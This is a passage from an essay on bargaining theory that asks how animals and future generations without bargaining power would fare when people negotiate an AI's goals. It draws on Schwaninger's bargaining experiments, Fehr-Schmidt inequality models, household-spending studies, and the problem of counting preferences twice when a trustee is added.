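It is much less accurate about who gives up the points. Suppose A would give the third person a third of whatever she controls and B would give nothing. If A's gift comes out of her own half, A keeps 24 points, B keeps 36 and the third person gets 12. Such agreements were rare. In 429 of the 456 agreements that gave the third person anything, the two bargainers kept exactly the same amount. When the third person got 12 points, the bargainers typically kept 30 each.

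None of the 720 opening offers had the proposer paying more than her partner towards the third person's share. The bargainers then made 890 counteroffers that would have raised this share. Both bargainers would have paid equally in 57% of these, and the partner would have paid more in 39%. The proposer offered to give up more than her partner in only 31, and 21 of those corrected an earlier offer that had favoured her.

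### What the same students chose alone

These students were sometimes willing to pay for someone else. *I Share, if You Share* (Schwaninger, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, also reports how they chose between fixed divisions when they decided alone. In four of the choices, one option gave 36 points to the chooser, 36 to another person and nothing to a third. The table shows how many students preferred the alternative.

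| Alternative to 36, 36, 0 (chooser, other person, third person) | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| 30, 36, 6 | 56% |
| 18, 36, 18 | 40% |
| 30, 30, 12 | 67% |
| 24, 24, 24 | 62% |

More than half were willing to give up 6 points and end up behind the other person, and 40% gave up half of their own points. In the bargaining rounds, hardly anyone offered to do this, probably because the other person in the table had no decision to make and so could not have contributed. A bargaining partner can contribute, but doesn't have to if the carer covers the whole amount.

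Bargaining also seems to have reduced the total given. If students who made these choices were paired at random, both would prefer 24, 24, 24 to 36, 36, 0 in about 38% of pairs, and both would prefer to leave the third person out in about 15%. In the bargaining itself, 24% of agreements gave the third person a full third, and many gave her a smaller amount. But 35% gave her nothing, more than twice the share of pairs in which both students would prefer that.

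An experiment by Karthik Panchanathan, Willem Frankenhuis and Joan Silk (2013), which Schwaninger discusses, also suggests that the habit of matching another person's contribution comes from negotiating together. Two people could each give money to the same recipient. When they decided separately and could make their gift depend on the other's, only 13% matched what the other gave, 51% ignored it, and 36% gave more to make up for a selfish partner. When the two could talk and had to keep their promises, they ended up with equal amounts in 75% of the agreements.

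### Three versions of the Nash solution

Schwaninger's three inequality models each give a different version of the Nash solution. Each model uses one number per bargainer to represent how much she dislikes inequality, but they differ in how she measures it.

In the simplest version, a bargainer compares her own points with the average of the other two people's points and dislikes the difference in proportion to its size. She doesn't care which of them gets the points she gives up, so a selfish partner can take them for himself. The third person gets a third of the points if both bargainers put a weight above 2/3 on this difference, and nothing otherwise.

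Another version, based on work by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, uses the same average but squares the difference, so large differences matter much more than small ones. As long as something is left for the third person, the Nash solution then gives each bargainer what he would have kept if he had decided alone, and the third person gets the rest. A bargainer who cares more keeps less. Of the three versions, this one is closest to the idea that carers give from their own share.

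In the version that fitted best, which uses a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a bargainer compares herself with each of the other people separately:

u_i = y_i − (α_i / 2) × (how far others are ahead of i) − (β_i / 2) × (how far others are behind i)

Here y_i is what bargainer i gets, and the gaps are added up over the other two people. The weight α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind (β ≤ α).

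This model implies that the two bargainers always keep equal amounts. Suppose they have equal shares and A gives one of her points to the third person. Her utility falls by 1 because she loses the point, and by α/2 because she is now one point behind B. It rises by β because the gap between her and the third person shrinks by two points. Since β is below 1, she is worse off overall. B is no better off, because he is now one point ahead of A but one point less far ahead of the third person, and the two effects cancel out. No efficient agreement therefore includes the gift.

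If both pay, neither falls behind the other. Let w be the fraction of the points that goes to the third person, with the bargainers dividing the rest equally. Each bargainer's utility is then proportional to

(2 − β) + (3β − 2) × w

up to w = 1/3. A bargainer with β above 2/3 therefore wants to raise w to a third, and one with β below 2/3 wants it to be zero. When they disagree, the Nash product rises with w as long as the proportional gain of the bargainer who wants more is larger than the proportional loss of the other. Working this out at w = 1/3 and at w = 0 gives two thresholds:

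- The third person gets a full third if β_A + β_B is at least 4/3.
- She gets nothing if β_A + β_B is at most 1 + (3/4) × β_A × β_B.

Between the thresholds, the third person gets an intermediate amount, but this range is narrow. If A's weight is 0.45, she gets nothing when B's weight is 0.70, about 11 points when it is 0.85, and 24 points when it is 0.90. The bargainer with the stronger preference usually gets his way, whether he wants to share or to keep everything, which is why so many agreements were all or nothing.

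| How bargainers measure inequality | What the third person gets | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Against the average, at a constant rate | A third if both weights are above 2/3, otherwise nothing | 10% |
| Against the average, squared | Whatever is left after each bargainer takes what he would keep if deciding alone | 69% |
| Against each person separately | Usually nothing or a third, with equal shares for the bargainers | 79% |

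The last column shows how much of the variation in the third person's share each version explains. A model can fit well just because it is flexible, so Schwaninger also fitted all three to 1,000 sets of random agreements. The pairwise version fitted the students' actual agreements better than the squared version did, even though the squared version fitted the random ones better.

The earlier paper also tried the average-care model, with Cobb-Douglas utilities in which each bargainer cares about both other people. Schwaninger found that its average squared error was 31, compared with 21 for the pairwise version and 214 for selfish bargainers. The average-care model fits about as well as the squared version, but it doesn't predict the equal payments.

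Schwaninger chose each bargainer's weight to fit the same agreements that the model then explains, so the 79% doesn't measure how well the model would predict new ones. People who gave more when deciding alone did tend to have higher weights. The average was 0.38 for students who had kept everything and 0.68 for those who had split evenly. But the correlation is only 0.40, and Schwaninger says that the choices people made alone could not directly predict how they bargained.

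The model also cannot explain why 40% of the students preferred 18, 36, 18 to 36, 36, 0. That preference requires β to be larger than 1 + α/2, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out. Kagel and Wolfe's responders did not behave as the model predicts either. The model describes how people bargain as equals better than it describes what they care about.

### Carers who will not pay alone

When one bargainer is indifferent, the voiceless party loses only that bargainer's contribution in the average-care model. In Vienna, the third person often lost the carer's contribution too. In the pairwise model's averages, two students with a weight of 0.68 give the third person a full third, but if one of them meets a student with a weight of 0.38, the third person gets nothing. The carer would need a weight above about 0.87 for that pair to give anything. The same student could therefore be generous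 in one round and give nothing in the next. On average, the largest and smallest amounts that a bargainer agreed to give differed by 21 points out of 72.

Equal payment also benefits carers, who under Yudkowsky's proposal would be the only ones paying for animals' protection. In Vienna, when a carer won the argument, her partner paid half. By refusing to pay alone, carers in effect demanded that everyone contribute, and they succeeded when their preferences were strong enough.

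The experiment's rules made this refusal worse for the third person than it might be elsewhere, because a student who accepted 36, 36, 0 could not give her any of the 36 points afterwards. Outside the laboratory, a bargainer could refuse to include the powerless party in the agreement and then give privately from her own share, as the 40% who chose 18, 36, 18 might well have done. An agreement that permanently fixes an AI's goals and leaves its owners nothing to give away would be more like the experiment.

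An experiment by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) suggests that equal payment is more widespread. Buyers and sellers could pay extra for a product that did not harm a third person, and they split the extra cost equally. Schwaninger also cites a study by Matthew Ellman and Paul Pezanis-Christou (2010), whose results suggest that teams give more to outsiders when they average their members' proposals than when the members must reach a consensus. This counts against bargaining as a way to protect outsiders, because a bargain requires everyone's consent, while averaging lets a generous member raise the amount given without persuading anyone.

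The way the talks went also affected the third person's share, although it would not matter in the Nash solution. More than half of the agreements came in the last ten seconds, because bargainers who disagreed about her share tended to wait for the other to give in instead of looking for a compromise. Caring and selfish students were about equally likely to give in. Carers made more of the opening offers, and these had a lasting influence. When the partner did not simply accept the opening offer, each extra point it gave the third person went with about a third of a point more for her in the final agreement. The preferences of the student who made the final proposal counted about three times as much as those of the student who accepted it.

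The experiment differs greatly from a negotiation over an AI's goals, since its bargainers were students with equal claims dividing about €10. Schwaninger notes that people bargaining freely depart from an equal split when one has a better claim to the money or when equality is wasteful, so governments of unequal strength may not insist on contributing equally. The small sum could make people look more or less generous than they would be with a fortune at stake. Giving away €3 is easy, but if a bargainer's own wants have diminishing returns, as in the example of the person who kept 9 units and gave away 41, she might give a far larger share of a fortune.

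The third person was also a student in the same session, taking part for the same reason. Hauser and colleagues' players voted to leave something for later groups, whom they would never meet, but those groups were also playing the same game. We might expect someone who leaves a fellow student with nothing to treat a pig no better, though she may care more about animals than about students.

### Mothers, fathers and grandmothers

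Parents bargain over much larger amounts, and for years. If a household's spending on children depends on how much the parents care about them, it should also depend on which parent has more say.

Suppose parent A would give the child a fifth of whatever she controls and parent B would give nothing. If they stopped cooperating, A would have an income of 0.2 and B would have 0.6. Together they can produce 1. The Nash solution divides the gain of 0.2 equally, so A controls 0.3 and the child gets a fifth of that, 0.06. If the government now moves 0.1 of income from B to A, she controls 0.4 and the child gets 0.08, although the household is no richer. If both parents had the same care parameter, every efficient agreement would give the child the same share, whichever parent received the money.

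Britain made a change of this kind between 1977 and 1979. Much of the state's support for families with children had come as a tax allowance, which usually increased the father's take-home pay. The government replaced it with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother. By 1980 a family with two children received about £500 a year, roughly 8% of an average man's earnings.

In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (1997), Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales compared what families spent before and after the change. They looked at clothing because the national spending survey recorded it separately for men, women and children. After the change, spending on children's and women's clothes rose relative to spending on men's. This is hard to explain if couples pool all their money and divide it the same way whoever earned it.

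The change affected the whole country at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other trends. Julie Hotchkiss (2005) found a similar rise in spending on women's clothes among couples without children, who received no child benefit. Jennifer Ward-Batts (2008), in *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, used individual household records and still found that spending shifted when the payment did. Spending on clothes is also an indirect measure of how well a child is doing. A mother may buy more of them because she does the shopping rather than because she cares more than the father.

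Esther Duflo (2003), in *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, used a more direct measure, the weight and height of young children. In the early 1990s, as apartheid was ending, South Africa greatly increased the old-age pensions it paid to black people. By 1993 the pension was about twice the median income per person, and more than a quarter of black children under five lived with someone who received it. Women could claim it from age 60 and men from 65. Duflo compared children who lived with someone old enough to claim it with children who did not, allowing for other differences between their households.

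Girls who lived with a woman receiving the pension were much better nourished. Their weight for height was about 1.2 standard deviations higher, and their height for age rose by a similar amount. Height reflects nutrition since before birth, so Duflo estimated the effect on height by testing whether the youngest children, who had lived with the larger pensions for more of their lives, gained more than older ones. Pensions paid to women did little for boys, and pensions paid to men had no similar effect on girls or boys.

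The pension was worth the same whether a grandfather or a grandmother received it, but the girls benefited only when it went to a grandmother. If this is because grandmothers cared more about the girls, then a party without bargaining power depends on someone who both cares about them and has money or influence. Care was also selective, since the grandmothers' pensions did little for boys in the same households, who were just as unable to bargain.

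Some later evidence gives less support to the idea that it matters which adult gets the money. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Najy Benhassine and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial in Morocco of small payments to poor rural families, which the government presented as help with schooling. Attendance rose considerably, but it made almost no difference whether the mother or the father received the payment. One explanation is that both parents already wanted their children in school, so shifting money between them changed little, as the model predicts for parents who care equally. Another is that fathers spent the money as mothers would have because the government had presented it as help with schooling.

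These household studies don't test the Nash solution in particular, since similar results would follow from any theory in which an adult's income gives her more say. The adults studied also had advantages that bargainers over an AI would lack. They lived with the children, could see whether they were thin, and could adjust their spending from week to week. A hungry child can cry or ask for food, and may one day look after the grandmother who fed her. People deciding now how an AI should treat hens and people born in 2150 will get no such reminders.

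## Adding trustees when bargainers already care: the double-counting problem

When separated parents go to court over a child, the judge may appoint a guardian to speak for her. People bargaining over an AI's goals could similarly add a trustee, whose only task is to represent a party that cannot take part. Hens or people born in 2150 would then have their own factor in the Nash product, even if no bargainer cared about them. But if some bargainers do care, adding a trustee double-counts the voiceless party's interest, which then enters the bargain through both the trustee and those bargainers' preferences.

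### Two bargainers and a trustee

Take A and B again, with care parameters of 0.2 and 0 and one unit to divide. Without a trustee, A keeps 0.4, B keeps 0.5 and the voiceless party gets w = 0.1. Now add a trustee whose utility is simply w and whose consent the others need. The Nash product gains a factor and becomes

x_A^0.8 × w^0.2 × x_B × w = x_A^0.8 × x_B × w^1.2

The exponents add up to 3, so each use gets a share equal to its exponent divided by 3. The voiceless party gets 1.2/3 = 0.4, B keeps 1/3, and A keeps 0.8/3, or about 0.267.

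If the trustee was meant to give the voiceless party the same standing as A and B, 0.4 is too much. Ignoring A's care would make her utility just x_A, so the product would be x_A × x_B × w and everyone would get a third. Ignoring her care in this way is laundering her preferences. The political philosopher Robert Goodin used the phrase "laundering preferences" as a chapter title in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*.

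The extra 0.067 that the voiceless party gets without laundering comes entirely from A. B keeps a third in both cases, because A's care only moves a fifth of her own weight from x_A to w. In the Lindahl equilibrium, A, B and the trustee each have a budget of a third. The trustee spends all of it on the voiceless party, and A adds a fifth of hers.

A would rather not give the voiceless party this extra share. If she could divide their combined share herself, she would keep four times as much as she gave, and the trustee has already secured far more than that for the voiceless party. The Nash solution takes the resources from her because her sympathy reduces the utility she loses by giving them up. If each party starts with a third and 0.01 moves from A to the voiceless party, the trustee's utility rises by 3%. A selfish A would lose 3%, so the product of the bargainers' utilities would not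 rise. The caring A loses only about 1.8%, because she values the voiceless party's gain, so the product rises. Further transfers keep raising it until A has 0.267.

The table compares four arrangements. The last column gives A's utility by her real preferences, including her sympathy, even where the bargain leaves that sympathy out. The last row shows a remedy discussed later, which gives the trustee less weight than a bargainer.

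| Arrangement | A keeps | B keeps | Voiceless party gets | A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trustee | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| Trustee, A's care counted | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.289 |
| Trustee, A's care laundered | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Trustee with weight 0.7, A's care counted | 0.296 | 0.370 | 0.333 | 0.303 |

A and the trustee want to help the same party, yet adding the trustee makes A worse off if the bargain counts her care for that party. If the bargain leaves out her care, adding the trustee makes her better off, because B now has to contribute too. B loses from the trustee in every version. So A, who is the most likely to campaign for a trustee, has good reason to ask that her care be left out.

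A also has a reason to hide her care for the voiceless party. Without a trustee, she gained nothing by pretending to be selfish, because the honest bargain already gave the same result as an equal split followed by her gift. With a trustee, pretending raises her utility from 0.289 to 0.333 and lowers the voiceless party's share from 0.4 to a third. Hiding her care has the same effect as laundering, so bargainers who can bluff would do much of the laundering themselves. The choice of rule therefore matters most under a scheme like CEV, which makes bluffing harder.

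### Adding up utilities instead

Most of the literature on double counting concerns a different rule, which chooses the outcome with the largest sum of utilities and gives the extra weight to different people. Suppose everyone's satisfaction is the logarithm of their resources, and each of n bargainers adds α times the voiceless party's satisfaction to their own. In the sum, each bargainer's satisfaction has a weight of 1. The voiceless party's satisfaction has a weight of 1 from the trustee and α from each bargainer, for a total of 1 + nα. If there are a thousand bargainers and α is 0.01, their care raises the voiceless party's weight from 1 to 11.

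Suppose there are two bargainers, A and B, and only A cares about the voiceless party. Her α is 0.25, which gives her the same preferences between divisions as a care parameter of 0.2. The weights on A, B and the voiceless party are then 1, 1 and 1.25, so A and B each keep 0.308 and the voiceless party gets 0.385. Laundering would again give everyone a third, so half of the voiceless party's extra share comes from B.

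The two rules treat care differently because the Nash solution gives each bargainer a fixed amount of weight to distribute, and caring about someone uses some of it. In a sum of utilities, caring adds weight for the person cared about without reducing the carer's own, so everyone else's share shrinks. This gives carers a motive to exaggerate. Without a trustee, the sum gives A and B 0.444 each and the voiceless party 0.111. If A claims to care twice as much as she does, the division becomes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. She prefers this because half of the voiceless party's gain comes from B's share. In the Nash bargain without a trustee, all of it would come from her own share, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

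Double counting therefore harms indifferent bargainers under the sum and the bargainer who cares under the Nash solution. One argument for ignoring people's care is that it lets them spend other people's shares. That argument is strong under the sum but much weaker under the Nash solution.

### Sarah and the people who love her

The argument for ignoring bargainers' care for others comes mainly from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin asks whether a majority's disapproval of how some people live could justify a ban. He argues against the form of utilitarianism that tells governments to satisfy as many preferences as possible. He thinks this doctrine appeals to us only because it treats people as equals, weighing everyone's preferences equally except for differences in strength.

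We would reject a constitution that counted Sarah's preferences twice as much as anyone else's. Suppose instead that the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and strongly prefer that her preferences count double. If officials include that preference in their calculation, Sarah will receive much more than she otherwise would. Dworkin argues that the neutral constitution then defeats its own equality as thoroughly as the one we would reject.

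A utilitarian can answer that officials are only registering that many people will be disappointed if Sarah doesn't get more, not endorsing the view that she deserves it. Dworkin replies that utilitarians believe nobody is more entitled than anybody else to have preferences satisfied, so they must hold that Sarah's admirers are wrong about her entitlement, and that a Nazi who wants Jews to have less is wrong too. They can't then treat the Nazi's wish as one more taste to satisfy, like a taste for poetry or pub games. Dworkin's complaint is that utilitarianism contradicts its own reason for counting preferences, and he says expressly that this does not depend on whether the government has literally counted a preference twice.

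*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), an article on the final form of this argument, questions whether there is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference prevailed, it would be for the utilitarian reason that it satisfied the most preferences. The Nazi believes he should win because his theory is true, so winning for a utilitarian reason would undermine his claim rather than confirm it. This seems logically right, but it would do little for the people his victory hurt.

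Harsanyi, whose defence of weighted sums was Critch's starting point, reached a position close to Dworkin's. He first proposed disregarding malicious preferences, such as sadism and envy, and later all preferences about other people, including kind ones. He worried, as in Sarah's case, that if other people's goodwill counts, a person with many well-wishers gets more weight than a person with few.

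Both arguments assume that the person with well-wishers already counts once. Sarah's own preferences are counted before anyone's love for her is added, but a hen without a trustee has no preferences counted in the bargain. If the rule discards A's concern for the hen to avoid counting the hen's interests twice, they will not count at all. Laundering A's preferences therefore makes sense only once the hen has a trustee. A proposal that borrows Dworkin's argument without supplying a trustee would leave the party without bargaining power worse off than ignoring the problem would.

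The arguments are also weaker in a Nash bargain, because Sarah's extra share comes from the people who care about her. Suppose ten people with equal standing, including Sarah, divide a unit, and five of the others care about her with a parameter of 0.1. Sarah's exponent is 1.5, so she gets 0.15 instead of 0.1. The five who care about her get 0.09 each, and the four who are indifferent to her still get 0.1 each. Sarah has more than those four for the same reason that a popular person gets more birthday presents, and it is hard to see what complaint they have.

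### A parent's stake in her child

A stronger objection to laundering is that it leaves out real suffering. When a child falls ill, her mother suffers too. Counting the mother's suffering does not count the child's twice, because they are different people with different losses. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, contrasts Dworkin's view with a similar reply from the economist Debraj Ray. Ray argues that parents take real pleasure in their children's happiness, so the utility they get from it is like any other.

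Eden notes that the case for ignoring people's concern for others is strongest where that concern is a moral view about what others should have. Someone who thinks, on reflection, that pigs should live better, and who sends money to a charity without feeling much either way, has no stake of her own for the bargain to protect. Her judgment is about the pigs' claim, which the trustee already represents. The mother has a personal stake as well as a judgment. One could therefore count only the part of people's care that makes their own lives go better or worse.

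Sorting preferences in this way would be difficult. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy reports that critics doubted whether anyone could draw a clear line between what people want for themselves and what they want for others. Dworkin argues that when people object to pornographic posters, their dislike of the sight is mixed with a low opinion of the people who enjoy it, and that our ordinary vocabulary for motives is too crude to separate the two. He thought a society could either treat all such mixed attitudes as tainted or allow for them with a more specific rule about how much harm a restriction may do. Someone who can't sleep after watching a film about a slaughterhouse also feels distress mixed with moral conviction, and probably wouldn't feel the distress without the conviction.

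According to the philosophical objection, the Nash bargain should count the child's welfare in the mother's utility if it is part of her own good. But when the child also has a trustee, counting it leaves the mother worse off, even by a measure that includes her care for the child (the row of the table in which A's utility is 0.289). She would therefore prefer that the bargain not count her care.

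### Love that goes both ways

A child might care about her mother too. Suppose the trustee speaks for everything the child wants, including her mother's welfare, and gives A's resources the same weight of 0.2 that A gives the child's. The trustee's utility is then w^0.8 × x_A^0.2, and the Nash product becomes

x_A^0.8 × w^0.2 × x_B × w^0.8 × x_A^0.2 = x_A × x_B × w

Everyone gets a third, as they would if the bargain ignored their care for one another. In this model, double counting is a problem only when care is not returned. Hens do not care about the people who campaign for them, so returned care cannot correct the double counting in their case.

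When a mother and child care about each other, her happiness depends on the child's, which depends in turn on hers, in an endless loop. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, report that Bell and Keeney (2009) avoided this loop, and double counting with it, by using only the value each person gets from his or her own outcomes. Simon and colleagues keep the loop and solve it. Suppose the mother's overall value is her own satisfaction plus half of the child's overall value, and the child's is built the same way. Substituting one equation into the other gives the mother 4/3 of her own satisfaction plus 2/3 of the child's. They suggest that the resulting functions could be used in models of bargaining, and they find that a solution exists in most cases, so circularity alone is no reason to launder preferences.

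### Alice, Bob and the larger apartment

Economists came to double counting through cost-benefit analysis. Governments deciding whether to build a road or clean up a river try to add up what the project is worth to everybody and compare the total with the cost. People may value the project partly for other people's sake, and the analyst has to decide whether to count that part of the value.

The amounts can be large. Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004) describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. Even if they overstated their generosity, including such answers would change the total a great deal.

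Bergstrom illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, a couple who are fond of each other but keep separate budgets. They can rent a larger apartment, with a study for her and a lounge for him, for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for her study and Bob would pay $100 for his lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have the room they want. Together they would pay $300 if the amounts they offer out of sympathy count and $200 if they don't, so whether the apartment is worth the extra rent depends on whether those amounts should count.

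The smaller total is correct. If Alice and Bob split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and loses $25. Each also feels the other's loss at half its size, so each is worse off by $37.50. The larger total is wrong because it includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but leaves out her regret that he has to pay for it. Counting both, sympathy makes the apartment a worse deal for them.

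Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, concluded that analysts should add up only what a project is worth to each person privately. According to Bergstrom, several environmental economists at the conference where Milgrom presented this found it hard to accept, and Michael Hanemann objected that a value people hold for others' sake is as legitimate as one held for any other reason. Bergstrom's result is closer to Milgrom's. If people care about one another's well-being as each person sees it, any project that passes Milgrom's private-value test could be paid for in a way that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. But some projects that fail the test could also be paid for in such a way, because a person who loses a little may be glad that somebody he cares about gains a lot.

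Because of that qualification, even a small, entirely wasteful project could count as an improvement if people would be happier with some money moved from one of them to another, and the money moved at the same time. Bergstrom therefore looks at cases in which no such transfer would please everyone. In those cases, under fairly mild technical assumptions, increasing a public good cannot benefit everyone if its marginal private value is below its cost.

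In the apartment example, sympathy for Bob cancels out because Bob pays rent. A hen pays nothing, so no regret about its costs offsets A's sympathy for it. More importantly, Milgrom's rule leaves out a person's concern for others because those others report their own private values, which the sum already includes. Whooping cranes report no values, so the sum doesn't include theirs. Bergstrom would still count people's survey answers about the value of wildlife, but he wants the surveys to ask how large a tax increase people would accept for themselves and others like them, instead of how much they would pay if the cranes' future depended on them alone.

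Like Dworkin's rule, the economists' rule would therefore leave out A's care once a trustee has brought the voiceless party's own interest into the account, and there is no case for leaving it out earlier.

### Planners who also speak for the future

Economists have worked out double counting in most detail for future generations, who have no bargaining power. A planner can value them directly or through their living parents' concern for them. Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning studied what happens when the planner does both. Adding a trustee to a bargain among caring parents would also count future generations both ways.

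*Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning 2007) models families in which parents care about their descendants and people's needs vary in ways that a planner cannot see. A planner who wants to help those in greatest need has to stop everyone else from claiming to be in need too. Because parents care about their children, the planner can do this by letting a family claim more now in exchange for less for its descendants. Each generation's claims change what the next one starts with, and the changes accumulate. If the planner values only the first generation's utility, which already includes its love for its descendants, the efficient plan makes inequality grow without limit and drives consumption towards zero.

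This does not happen when the planner also gives later generations some direct weight. Families that have fallen behind recover over time, and nobody is trapped in misery. The direct weight can be very small, and it may even shrink towards zero for distant generations. With it, the planner counts the future more heavily than the parents do. This is deliberate double counting, and in this model it makes the outcome tolerable. A planner responsible only to the parents had a reason to use their children's prospects as an incentive, even though the parents loved their children.

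Eden asks how much double counting changes the balance between generations. Suppose a parent's utility is her own satisfaction plus β times her child's, and a planner adds up the utilities of parent and child, treating generations equally. The child's satisfaction then gets a weight of 1 + β and the parent's gets 1. If β is 0.5, the child counts 1.5 times as much as the parent. Now add a grandparent who cares about the parent in the same way. The parent's weight also rises to 1.5, so parent and child count equally. Only the grandparent still has a weight of 1, because the model doesn't include the grandparent's own parent.

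Eden proves that the effect cancels in this way for an infinite sequence of generations if the population grows at a constant rate and the planner gives enough weight to later generations. For more realistic population growth, she calculates that the remaining effect is negligible even under extreme assumptions about how much people care. On this view, everyone is loved about equally, so the dispute between Dworkin's side and Ray's matters little for policy towards the future.

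The argument depends on counting the dead, because the parent's extra weight comes from the grandparent and vanishes if the planner considers only people from the present onwards. Eden thinks there are reasons to respect the wishes of earlier generations. For instance, a planner who could make binding promises to them would later have to act as if they still counted. But nobody expects past generations to have seats in a bargain over an AI. The bargainers would be the first generation in the chain, so their care would give their children extra weight that the bargainers themselves don't get. The balance between later generations would be unaffected.

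People also care more about some parties without bargaining power than about others. They care much more about dogs than about fish, for example, and the cancellation would not narrow the gap between the two.

### Laundering when many people care

In the example with A and B, laundering gives the voiceless party a third and improves A's position. It is much worse for the voiceless party when many bargainers care. Without a trustee, the 100 bargainers with care parameters of 0.2 give the voiceless party 0.2. Adding a trustee with the same weight as a bargainer raises this to 21/101, or about 0.208, and leaves the bargainers almost as well off. If their preferences are also laundered, the product has 101 equally weighted factors, and the voiceless party's share falls to about 0.01.

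The bargainers don't want this either, because laundering lowers each one's utility by about 35% by their own preferences. It undoes their agreement to give together and returns resources that none of them wanted back on those terms. Separate gifts wouldn't repair the damage, since each bargainer wants to have four times as much as the voiceless party and already has no more than it does. The Nash solution is supposed to avoid outcomes that everyone would like to change, but laundering produces one here.

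Whether bargainers prefer laundering or counting their care depends on how many of them there are and how much they care. With a care parameter of 0.2 and a trustee of equal weight, each bargainer prefers laundering if there are seven or fewer of them, and is better off if the bargain counts their care if there are eight or more. A small group of governments could reasonably agree to keep sympathy out of the calculation once a trustee was present. But in a bargain among everyone alive, laundering would lose most of what the voiceless party could hope for.

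Laundering a large group's preferences could still work if the trustee had more weight. To give the voiceless party a share of 0.2 among 100 laundered bargainers, the trustee would need 25 times the weight of a bargainer. Someone would have to choose that number, and the obvious basis for choosing it would be how much the bargainers care, but laundering discards that information.

### Giving the trustee less weight

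A second remedy leaves the bargainers' preferences alone and reduces the trustee's weight to allow for them. In the weighted Nash solution, each gain is raised to a power that represents that party's bargaining strength. If the trustee has the power k and every bargainer has 1, the exponents of w add up to the total care plus k, and

w = (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n + k) / (n + k)

If designers want the voiceless party to get a target share t, they can solve this for k:

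k = (n × t − (a_1 + … + a_n)) / (1 − t)

With A and B as the bargainers and a target share of one third, k = (2/3 − 0.2) / (2/3) = 0.7. The voiceless party then gets 0.9/2.7, or one third, the same share it would get with laundering and a full trustee.

The last row of the table shows that the other shares differ, with A keeping 0.296 instead of a third and B keeping 0.370. The reduction counts A's contribution toward what the voiceless party is owed, but B gets the benefit. A is about as well off as without a trustee. The reduction is enough for designers who only want to hit the target, but anyone who thinks A and B share the duty equally will prefer to launder.

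The formula also requires knowing how much the bargainers care. If the designers believe that A's parameter is 0.2 and it is really 0, they will set k at 0.7, and the voiceless party will get 0.26. If A successfully hides her care, they will set k at 1 and everyone will get a third. She will have shifted part of her contribution to B without reducing the voiceless party's share, so she would feel little guilt.

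### Trustees only where care is scarce

The designers could also appoint trustees only for parties that would otherwise do badly, such as farmed fish, and not for pets or bargainers' own children. This avoids double counting for parties that bargainers already care about a lot, but with a strict cut-off, a party near the boundary can end up worse off because a bargainer cares more about it. Suppose the rule appoints a full trustee for any party that would get less than 0.15 without one. If A's care parameter is 0.2, the voiceless party would get 0.1, so it qualifies and ends up with 0.4. If A's parameter is 0.3, the party gets 0.15 and doesn't qualify, which leaves it with five eighths less than when A cared less.

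Giving the trustee just enough weight to bring the voiceless party's share up to 0.15 removes the jump. The voiceless party then gets 0.15 or the bargainers' average care, whichever is larger. Average care above 0.15 still helps it, but care below that only changes how much each bargainer gives up. If A and B are both selfish, each keeps 0.425 and the voiceless party gets 0.15. If A has a care parameter of 0.3 and B is still selfish, A keeps 0.35, B keeps 0.5, and the voiceless party still gets 0.15. A's care has only moved 0.075 from her to B.

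### When bargainers want only a minimum

So far the carers have always wanted more for the voiceless party, however much it had. Many people's concern for animals has a limit. They object to cages and painful slaughter, but would have no particular wish to give more to a hen that was already comfortable.

Suppose A accepts an agreement only if it gives the voiceless party at least a quarter, and her utility is then just her own share, x_A. Without a trustee, the Nash solution gives the voiceless party exactly 0.25 and A and B 0.375 each. With a trustee, it gives everyone a third. That is more than A demands for the voiceless party, so her demand makes no difference, and the outcome is the same as under laundering. This follows from contraction independence, because A's minimum removes only options that the bargainers would not have chosen anyway.

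A then has nothing to gain by hiding her concern, and no one has to measure it. If she insists on 0.4 for the voiceless party, it gets 0.4 and A and B keep 0.3 each. Her demand raises the trustee's third to 0.4 instead of being added to it. A bargainer's minimum exceeds the trustee's share more often in larger groups, because a trustee of equal weight secures less. Among ten bargainers the trustee would secure one eleventh, so A's minimum of a quarter would apply instead, and all ten would keep 0.075 each.

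The demand has to be a real condition of her agreement, as it is here, and the others have to believe her. The demand also has to be about what the voiceless party ends up with. In a follow-up to one of the wildlife surveys that Bergstrom discusses, about 40% of people said they would pay because they wanted to do their fair share, which a trustee can't do for them.

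## Interests that no bargainer cares about

In the Cobb-Douglas model, a voiceless party's share is the average of the bargainers' care parameters. If all of them are zero, the party gets nothing, even if it consists of ten billion hens. A trustee would help, but the bargainers would have to agree to appoint one, and each would be giving up part of his own share for a party he doesn't care about.

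Bargainers who don't care about a party may also allow it to be harmed. Just as Pareto optimality required cruelty when one bargainer mildly enjoyed it and nobody else minded, it would require these bargainers to allow a new feed that saves a farmer a cent per bird but leaves the birds in constant pain.

People sometimes protect a being they don't care about because doing so serves another of their interests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes theories, including Kant's, on which hurting an animal is wrong only because it damages the morality of the person who does it. People who believed this might ban dogfighting to protect the spectators' morals. A government may look after bees because crops need them, or stop farmers from crowding chickens because it fears bird flu. Such protection lasts only as long as the reason for it. The United States had about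 26 million horses and mules around 1920, when farms depended on them, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had replaced them.

### Beings outside anyone's care

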